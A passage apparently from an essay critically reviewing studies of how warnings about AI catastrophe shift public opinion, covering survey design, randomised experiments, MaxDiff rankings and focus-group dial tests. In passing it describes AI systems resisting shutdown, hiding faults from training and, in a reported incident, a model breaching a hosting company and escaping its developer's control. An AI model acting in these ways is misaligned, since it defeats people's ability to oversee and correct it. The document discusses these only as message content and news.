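This makes it risky to compare one survey's estimates with another's. The Harvard audience, for example, might have given lower initial estimates if the organisers had offered different ranges. Comparing the same people's answers before and after a message is safer, because the format stays the same.

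The AI Impacts survey also gives a rough idea of how much people's answers vary. Although participants saw only one-sided arguments, 15% lowered their estimates. Some had reconsidered, and others had probably answered carelessly. A study that counts everyone whose answer goes up as persuaded, as the Observatory did, will count careless increases as successes and ignore the matching careless decreases.

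Random changes in people's answers cannot explain the Harvard result, because they would have split much more evenly between rises and falls. But they could explain much of a one- or two-point rise in any study that doesn't report how many people moved each way. Neither the Observatory nor the Harvard organisers used a placebo, so nobody knows how much of their rises an irrelevant article or talk would have produced.

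### Wilson's four texts

Wilson's 2025 pilot was the smallest of the three studies and led to the most ambitious conclusion. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues that only a mass movement can slow AI development enough to make it safe. He tested whether reading a short text could make people more concerned about AI. He recruited 80 Americans through Prolific for $125.71 and included the answers of 20 friends and relatives from an earlier trial run. Each of the texts he tested had 25 readers.

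The first text reported experts' worries. The second explained how an AI system might follow its instructions too literally and seek resources or resist shutdown to complete its task. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no good way to tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The fourth told a story in which companies train away each visible fault in their AI systems, the systems become better at hiding the rest, and people gradually lose control.

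After reading, people said whether the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and whether it had affected their views on federal regulation. Each question had one answer for "less", one for "no change" and three for "more" ("slightly", "moderately" and "much"). Wilson scored these from −1 to 3.

| Text | Average time | More concerned | Mean concern score | More supportive of regulation |
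|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' worries | 1 min 37 s | 80% | 1.52 | 72% |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 72% | 1.24 | 76% |
| Eight-year-old heir | 3 min 11 s | 80% | 1.36 | 76% |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 84% | 1.88 | 96% |

Overall, 79% of readers said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less concerned. The story came first on both questions, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant for concern (p = .179) or regulation (p = .400). If all four texts worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences in concern at least this large about 18% of the time. Wilson acknowledges that he cannot say which text works best. He would have needed about 210 readers to have a good chance of detecting differences in concern of the size he observed.

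Vividness aside, the story may have scored high on regulation because it contains a debate in which one speaker proposes regulating all AI companies so that they move slowly and safely. Readers then had to say whether they supported regulation. CNN and CNBC had the same advantage in the Observatory's question about a pause.

Wilson's text on experts also did much better than the one in the AI Impacts survey. Four-fifths of its readers reported more concern, and its mean score was the second highest of the four. It named well-known people who had called for a pause, ranked AI above nuclear war as a danger, and said that most researchers in a large survey gave at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The different wording may have helped, but Wilson also asked about concern rather than the probability of extinction. A reader who had expected a 24% chance of extinction could lower that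 figure after reading the text and still report more concern because important people were taking the matter seriously.

### Asking once about change, or twice about the level

The Observatory and AI Impacts asked people for their views before and after showing them the material. Wilson asked readers only afterwards and relied on them to judge whether their views had changed.

Suppose 100 people read one of the researcher's texts, and 70 of them already rate their worry about AI at seven out of ten. The text changes nobody's mind. If the researcher asks for a rating before and after reading, the 70 answer seven both times, and the average change is zero. If he only asks afterwards whether the text made them more concerned, many of the 70 will tick "slightly more" or "much more", because those are the closest options to saying they are worried. He would then wrongly report that most readers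 became more concerned.

Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people do answer this way. In one test, they described a Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also ran a randomised experiment in which only some people read about the accusation, and everyone said how likely they were to support him. Contrary to the answers people had given about their own change, the accusation lowered support among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale and made almost no difference to Democrats, who had little support to withdraw.

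Answers to the question about change pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons with the experiments, which covered ten pieces of information and both parties. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* later corrected some other details but did not change this count. When Graham and Coppock let people state their view first, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. People who had already stated their view had less need to express it through the question about change.

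Graham and Coppock worked mostly with political topics, and the fall was much smaller among people who supported neither party. Views on AI catastrophe follow party lines much less closely, so Wilson's answers may be less affected. But the problem also appears in questions that aren't about politicians. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people asked directly said they had become more concerned about COVID after a new variant appeared. SurveyMonkey asked another group how concerned they were and how concerned they would have been without the variant, a method that Graham and Coppock recommend when no earlier answer exists. By that measure, 17% had become more concerned. Lumley (2022), a statistician, advises asking the same question at different times instead of asking people whether their opinion has changed.

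Wilson's answer options added to the problem, because three of the five meant "more" concern and only one meant "less". Someone who answered at random would report more concern 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. The real readers reached 79% and 1.50, so they were not answering at random, but their results should be judged against 60% and 1.0 rather than zero.

AI Impacts had asked people for a probability before and after they read short arguments on a similar subject, and only 20% raised their estimate. The texts and outcomes differed from Wilson's, so the gap between that 20% and his 79% does not measure the error in his question. But it shows that readers should not take his figure as the share of people whose minds a three-minute text can change.

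### Whether opinion is easily moved

Wilson writes that his results "confirm" that influencing the public's views of AI catastrophe is "highly tractable". He bases this partly on a standard measure, Cohen's f, of 0.228 for concern, which he takes to mean that the reading had a moderate impact. But Cohen's f, as he calculated it, measures how far apart the average scores for the four texts were. It would have been zero if every text had left readers' concern unchanged or had raised it equally, so it cannot show that reading any of them had an effect.

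He needed a comparison group for that. If 60% of people who read a placebo text had also reported more concern about AI, the questionnaire would have accounted for most of his headline figure. The lack of clear differences between his texts makes this worry more serious. The texts may all have been persuasive, or readers may have guessed from a survey about dangerous AI that they were expected to be worried. The 20 friends and relatives had another reason to give the expected answer. Wilson thanks them for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, whether they were interested or "just too polite to tell me to stop".

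His pilot result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one. That is a good reason to run a better study, but not to build a movement on the assumption that three minutes is enough.

A much earlier study, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), came closer to an answer. Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. About half of the readers rated their concern from 1 to 10 before and after reading. The others rated it only afterwards, because Alexander feared that people who remembered their first answer would raise it to please him. The two halves gave similar results.

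Concern rose by about half a point. Readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, and the effects of the four essays did not differ significantly from each other. So the essays probably had some effect of their own, at least on people who already liked Alexander's blog. One blog reader objected that participants could tell which essay was the placebo and might simply have been polite about the others. Alexander replied that he kept getting comments from people who could not see what their essay had to do with AI risk.

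## Randomised experiments with comparison groups

Since Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment on blog readers, academic researchers have run similar experiments on thousands of people with no special interest in the subject. The largest tested the common criticism that warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

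Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the idea that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the problems AI is already causing. This criticism became prominent in 2023, when governments began to discuss whether AI could end humanity. In June that year, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing problems in the present. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and a Washington Post article in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe.

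In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on individual readers. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three experiments in February, May and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read headlines about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

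Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome, but the question mixed up whether AI could do something with how likely it was to happen. So in the second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely each outcome was over the next ten years and what impact it would have if it occurred. The third study used all three measures. If the distraction hypothesis were right, people who had read about extinction would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

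| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
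| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions before they collected the data. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

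The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, contrary to the distraction hypothesis, but only one of those six increases was statistically significant after adjustment.

The exception, which is the critics' best evidence, comes from the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a result that only just missed the adjusted threshold for significance. But when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive. The published p-value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. The second study's participants were half British and the third's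 were all American, so an effect confined to British readers would fit both results, although there is no obvious reason to expect one.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact, which is harder to explain, because human extinction would plainly have a greater impact than biased software. Perhaps people put anything serious near the top of the scale, or gave a lower score to an outcome they did not believe in.

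Separate ratings are also a lenient test of distraction, because someone can give both kinds of harm eight out of ten and still talk about only one of them. A stricter test would make people choose, for example by dividing a fixed budget between the two. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of immediate harms, which a newspaper that had dropped the subject would not do.

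*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, draws a similarly limited conclusion. The result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose which issue to address, while survey participants do not. Kayser-Bril's complaint about AI executives and the European Commission concerns institutions of this kind, so the experiments neither support nor refute it.

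### From five headlines to an hour-long talk

Testing headlines is realistic because many people come across the subject that way, but headlines are a poor substitute for a talk. Most people could read five headlines and their introductions in a minute or two, whereas Soares's audience at Harvard spent an hour on one argument and heard why a system might go wrong and how he answered objections. A talk could have a larger effect than a headline, or the opposite effect if the audience finds the reasons weaker than expected.

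A talk could also distract people from present harms in ways that the headlines could not. A speaker may argue that present harms are trivial beside extinction, a comparison that separate news items don't make. A talk spent entirely on extinction also leaves no time to explain present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software. Organisers could test for this by randomly assigning people to two versions of a talk, one with ten minutes on present harms and one without, and then asking everyone to divide an imaginary budget between present and future risks.

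### Length, vividness and wording

Longer texts seem to have larger effects than single sentences. In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people read a sentence about AI's promise, a sentence about its dangers (including the end of humanity), or neither. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

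In May 2024, another research team gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI would improve healthcare, jobs, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects negatively, warning for instance that students might no longer learn to write. All participants read a brief definition of AI, and the control group read only that. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

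The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. The negative article also raised people's rating of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive article did not reduce support for regulation. These effects are clear, but they come from a mix of everyday concerns, so they give little indication of how people would respond to an argument about losing control of AI.

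The negative article reduced people's faith in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, a side effect that a campaign for AI regulation might not want. A tester who had asked only about regulation would have missed it.

Two details of the study are reasons for caution. The published article reports identical coefficients for whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether they support its development, which may be a copying error. The team also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a mock article, but this rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. After all exclusions, 1,330 people remained in the control group, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two groups. If people who rush through surveys have different views about AI, the differences between the groups were no longer due only to chance.

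An experiment from 2023 tested whether a story about one person is more effective than a statistic. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They gave each story two versions with the same length, tone and other such features. One version followed a single victim, and the other gave figures for the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern before and after reading one story.

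Concern rose after every story, and significantly more after those with an individual victim. Readers were assigned to versions at random, so this difference is good evidence that the choice of version affected concern. The evidence that the stories raised concern in general is weaker, because no comparison group read an unrelated story. The researchers attribute the difference between versions to vividness, because readers found the stories about individuals more vivid and a statistical analysis linked vividness to concern. This is plausible, but a named victim may also arouse sympathy, and readers who were already becoming worried may have found a story more vivid for that reason.

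The result is hard to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet. But the victim need not be real, since the most compelling story was a fictional one, set in the future, about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed. One reader of the study objected that very specific scenarios of AI takeover seem to backfire. The same method could easily test this.

Hou and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only how human the machine sounded. Participants read seven or eight pages, and the whole task took 38 minutes on average. The researchers analysed the results using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike the likelihood ratio from the Harvard book talk, which used the single best-fitting effect, a Bayes factor averages over a range of possible effects. It can therefore provide evidence that a message had no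 effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

When Hou and colleagues combined the texts on language models with those on recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven measures. The inconclusive measures included views on losing control of AI, which matter most to people campaigning to prevent human extinction.

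Wording may also affect trust in AI, which Hou and colleagues did not measure. In a German experiment in which 862 people read a news-style article about AI, machine-like wording increased trust in the technology.

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the 97 people who read warnings of catastrophe came to see AI's effect on society as more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Both results come from comparing these readers before and after, without subtracting any change among people who read neutral texts. The questions about safety testing were different after the reading, so confidence may have fallen only because the new questions invited more pessimistic answers. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing. Surprisingly, the readers' views on losing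 control of AI showed no clear change.

### Dates, messengers and videos

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people care more about transformative AI if they think it is coming soon, as campaigners often assume. Their experiment with 2,440 US adults is summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no timeline.

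Taken together, the three versions increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. They did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Nearer dates generally had no more effect than distant ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found that date more believable.

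This does not mean that the 2060 version worked better than the 2026 version, because one version can pass the significance threshold while another narrowly misses it, even if their effects are almost the same. The university's account also says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which does not fit the study's abstract. The experiment is also dated, because "2026" was a forecast for its participants and people asked now would have two more years of experience with AI.

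A more recent trial fits the finding that people can worry more without changing their minds about policy, though it measured willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay, describes a preregistered randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. After reading about different harms from AI, people were least willing to act on human extinction, which scored 14 out of 100. Extinction also did badly in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Neither result conflicts with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them want to act.

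Few randomised experiments have tested who should deliver a warning. One online experiment on AI's environmental effects varied both the message and the messenger. Negative messages increased support for regulation, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made little difference. This gives some reason to doubt the Existential Risk Observatory's theory that Fox News items did badly because people distrusted the channel. However, many people respect both scientists and journalists, so the experiment does not show what happens when a warning comes from someone the audience dislikes.

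Statements about what scientists agree on may have some effect. In two other preregistered experiments, such statements indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. They made people think that scientists agreed more, which was associated with favourable beliefs and hope. An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups, for the same reason that the vividness result is.

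Specialists may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that gave AI experts a randomly chosen warning or a baseline article and found no clear difference. It also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so this does not show that teaching experts about it would raise their concern.

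The closest thing to a good test of video comes from international relations. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with images and a short text. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect, but it did not. The Observatory found that videos raised estimates of extinction risk more than articles did. That finding therefore needs a proper test in which some people watch a film and others read the same script.

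A 2025 pilot on the effects of a US–China conflict scenario had only 42 participants and a p-value of 0.040, which is weak evidence.

### Effect sizes on one scale

These studies used scales of different lengths, so a change of 0.3 points can be large in one and small in another. A rough solution is to divide each change by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 5 that distance is four points, so a rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale.

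| Message and outcome | Comparison group | Average change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines: AI's capability to cause existential harm, first study | Yes | 0.28 on 1–5 | 7% |
| The same, third study | Yes | 0.25 on 1–5 | 6% |
| The same, third study | Yes | 0.31 on 1–10 | 3% |
| Negative mock article: expected effects of AI | Yes | 0.80 on 1–7 | 13% |
| Negative mock article: importance of regulation | Yes | 0.21 on 1–7 | 4% |
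| Observatory's 2022 items: chance of extinction | No | 6.8 on 0–100 | 7% |
| Observatory's 2023 items: concern | No | 0.7 to 1.5 on 0–10 | 7–15% |
| Harvard book talk: chance of extinction or disempowerment | No | 6.4 on 0–100 | 6% |
| AI Impacts' arguments: the same | No | 1.3 on 0–100 | 1% |

The conversion is crude because it ignores how much people's answers vary. In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, for example, the same headlines moved the same judgement by 6% of one scale and 3% of another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcomes also differ, and people may change a general opinion more readily than a probability.

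Even so, the two kinds of study overlap more than their best-known figures suggest. Results from studies without a comparison group seem much larger mainly because they are shares of people, which can be high even when the average changes little. Wilson reported that 52% of people who read one short text became moderately or much more concerned, and the Observatory found that 40% moved AI up their list.

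Adding a comparison group would probably reduce the averages as well, because some of the change comes from the survey itself. A pilot in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows how this can happen. FrameWorks, which studies how to communicate social issues, asked 250 people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, for example that it searches for patterns in data. The participants then answered unrelated questions, read one of five definitions of AI as a tool for finding patterns, and rated the nine statements again.

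Their scores improved, and FrameWorks concluded that seeing such a definition was enough to improve understanding. But everyone had read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from thinking about the same statements twice. People may also have been partly repeating what they had just read. For its main experiments, on how to explain bias in AI, FrameWorks recruited 7,867 adults and included a control group that went straight to the questions.

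Small studies can also exaggerate the effect of their best message. When a researcher tests ten messages on 50 people each, the winner is probably both fairly good and lucky. With a thousand people per message, luck would account for much less of the winner's lead. A preregistered plan also helps, because it makes it harder to report only the measure that moved most.

If the control group reads nothing, the difference between the groups will include any demand effect, where participants change their answers because of what they think the study is about. People who have just read five headlines about extinction can guess what the researchers are interested in more easily than people who have read none.

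*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, used two comparison groups to help check whether people were changing their answers to please the researchers. People in the main group spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI program about how delayed medical care might affect them. One comparison group used the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The other read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured, which also made the researchers' sympathies fairly obvious but was not about the reader. If the personal story changed opinions more than the girl's story did, a wish to please the researchers would be a less likely explanation. Hoes and Gilardi could make a similar check by comparing people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms, since both groups read bad news about AI.

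## Message rankings and dial-tested focus groups

A randomised experiment becomes expensive when a campaign has many messages to compare. If a researcher divided 1,063 people among 18 messages and a control group, each group would have about 56 people. Two messages would then have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

Campaigners often choose cheaper methods, in which each person judges several messages or a whole script. In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show approval or disapproval. In a 2025 MaxDiff survey, extinction ranked last of six themes. Dial tests in 2026 suggested that people take the risk of catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real incident.

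### How the Seismic study ranked 18 messages

For the Seismic Foundation's study, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited respondents through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could to make the comparison fair.

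Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Counting repeats, each respondent saw 60 messages and the whole sample saw 63,780, or about 3,540 showings per message.

MaxDiff has advantages over ratings. If a survey asks people to rate 18 warnings out of ten, some will give everything a nine and others will never go above six. Choosing from four warnings at a time makes both groups say which they prefer, and it is easier than ranking all 18.

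The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose respondents saw a message about office jobs 3,540 times, picked it as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 532 times. Its score would be:

(1,240 − 532) ÷ 3,540 = 0.20

A message would score 1 if people always chose it as best and −1 if they always chose it as worst. If people chose at random, they would pick it as best and as worst about a quarter of the time each, so its score would be close to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to have used this kind of score, because they say an average of zero means that people chose the messages as best and worst almost equally often.

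The study is less clear about what people were judging. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they describe participants as choosing the most and least "compelling" messages in each set, and someone can find a warning compelling without intending to act on it.

### Why at least one theme had to score below zero

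The respondents judged 15,945 sets, picking one best and one worst message from each. The 18 messages together therefore received equal numbers of best and worst picks, and subtracting one total from the other leaves zero. If all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Unless the six themes tie exactly, at least one must score below zero, however persuasive its messages are.

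A smaller, invented test shows what this can hide. It has six messages, one per theme, and everyone ranks them in the same order. Each person sees all 15 possible sets of four messages. The MaxDiff scores in the table follow from these rules. The other two columns show, for two imaginary towns, how many more people per 100 would sign a petition after reading each message.

| Message | MaxDiff score in both towns | Extra signatures, first town | Extra signatures, second town |
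|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +1.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Children | +0.4 | 11 | 3 |
| Weapons | +0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Inequality | −0.1 | 9 | −1 |
| Mental health | −0.4 | 8 | −3 |
| Extinction | −1.0 | 7 | −5 |

A campaigner who had only the MaxDiff scores could not tell which of the two towns they came from. Every message gains signatures in the first town, where the warning about extinction gains more than half as many as the message about jobs, but the same warning reduces the number of signatures in the second.

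A message's score also depends on which other messages are tested. If the researchers had replaced the three messages about jobs with three about AI-generated spam, the existential risk message would probably have scored higher, even with the same wording. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking after each set whether any of the four messages would make the respondent act, or by including a placebo message, like the AI Impacts argument about music.

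### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk came last.

| Theme | Result across the sample | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
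| Children | High, with little variation between messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, with one very unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the study's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", a claim campaigners have since repeated. In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, and young adults ranked it above two other themes.

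The unpopular message about mental health began "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, so a campaign that dropped mental health because of its poor average would have been reacting almost entirely to one message.

The same problem could affect any of the themes. Each message was shown about 3,540 times, enough that its score should be accurate to within a few hundredths, but only three sentences represented everything a campaigner might say about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages. They still conclude that theme matters more than style, since jobs and children did well in every style they tried. That is reasonable evidence for those two themes, but a different sentence about extinction might still score much better than the ones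 tested.

Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, which made it less clear that jobs are the best theme. Participants cared a lot about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Participants who talked about children, by contrast, kept returning to the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Messages about children may therefore be better at getting people to write to a politician, even if messages about jobs hold their attention better.

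### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues had reasons to expect extinction to do badly. They offer three explanations, all taken from research on other subjects.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing worldview and self-esteem. Someone who hears that everyone will die may therefore notice the message but dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual because they can face such a warning and act on it.

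They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, without realising that no kingdom could supply the last square. Progress in AI might speed up in a similar way if AI systems help to build better ones. People who underestimate such growth would find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic.

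The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Most people have a job or know a child, so messages about jobs or children relate to their own lives more directly than messages about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

The study's results fit poorly with the first explanation. A warning about weapons of mass destruction is also a reminder of death, yet that theme outperformed existential risk, inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also show that worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of each of the two teenagers' deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. They take the contrast as evidence for the self-reference effect, but it also suggests that mentioning death does not by itself make people turn away.

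The MaxDiff test provides little evidence about whether having to imagine exponential growth affects how people receive a warning. To test this, a researcher would need two versions of the same warning, only one of which relied on accelerating progress. The explanation may help account for the reception of a long scenario, but a one-sentence message can warn of extinction without requiring anyone to imagine a growth curve.

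Personal reference fits the results best, since messages about jobs and children ranked highest. But people aged 65 and over, most of whom have reached retirement age, responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and non-parents ranked children second. Both groups may have been thinking of their families or neighbours, but if "personal" includes other people's jobs and children, the theory could explain almost any result. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, even though these are also part of everyday life.

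Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI. Their literature review points to a simpler explanation: most people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and people find a warning less compelling if they don't believe it. Campaigners should stop mentioning extinction if people avoid thoughts of death, but could offer better evidence if people doubt the danger.

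### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious ran separate focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

In a typical dial test, participants start with the dial in the middle, turn it up when they like what they hear and turn it down when they don't. A computer averages the settings every second or so and draws a line for each group alongside the script. The moderator can then ask people why the line fell at a particular sentence. A MaxDiff survey gives each message only a total score, so it cannot show which sentence people disliked.

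Engagious expected that a script would work best if it began with problems people already recognised and used the credibility gained there to introduce catastrophic risks. Its recommended script has four stages:

1. It describes current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. It tells the story of a recent incident in which an AI model got out of its developer's control.
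3. It warns of future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain power over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. It proposes government action, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The other proposals were tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

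The first round did not include the second stage. Its script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had themselves given warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants still supported the proposed policies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July OpenAI's statement that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As more details emerged, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants in the second round had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed believable to both liberals and conservatives.

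This finding suggests that the first script failed because it lacked evidence, not because people refused to think about catastrophe. It also fits the first round's split over the executives. A warning from Musk or Altman persuades only listeners who trust him or think that a company head has no reason to exaggerate, while a breach that a company admits to is harder to dismiss.

The comparison between rounds is weak, though, because Engagious changed several things at once. The second script included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The news had also changed by August. Engagious could have isolated the effect of the incident by playing two versions of the August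 script to randomly chosen groups, with the story of the breach in only one.

Engagious does not name the client that commissioned the work or say how many people took part, and neither fact seems to be public elsewhere. In its summary, Engagious calls the incident's persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no dial scores. Focus groups usually have fewer than a dozen members, so a difference between liberals and conservatives could come from a few people. The study also had no separate groups for moderates or for people with little interest in politics.

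A dial setting can also be ambiguous. Someone who hears that an AI model hacked a company may turn the dial down because the news is bad, or up because the speaker has made a good point. The group discussion helps clarify which they meant, but participants hear each other's opinions there, and one confident person who compares the breach to *Terminator* may influence what the others say.

Participants in the second round often mentioned films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *I, Robot*, as well as particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such stories make AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. Engagious thinks the stories gave participants a familiar reference point. Both could be right, since a film can help people imagine a danger but also make it hard to believe until something similar happens.

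The discussions also produced details that a ranking would miss. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared US rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners could use these points to prepare for audience questions.

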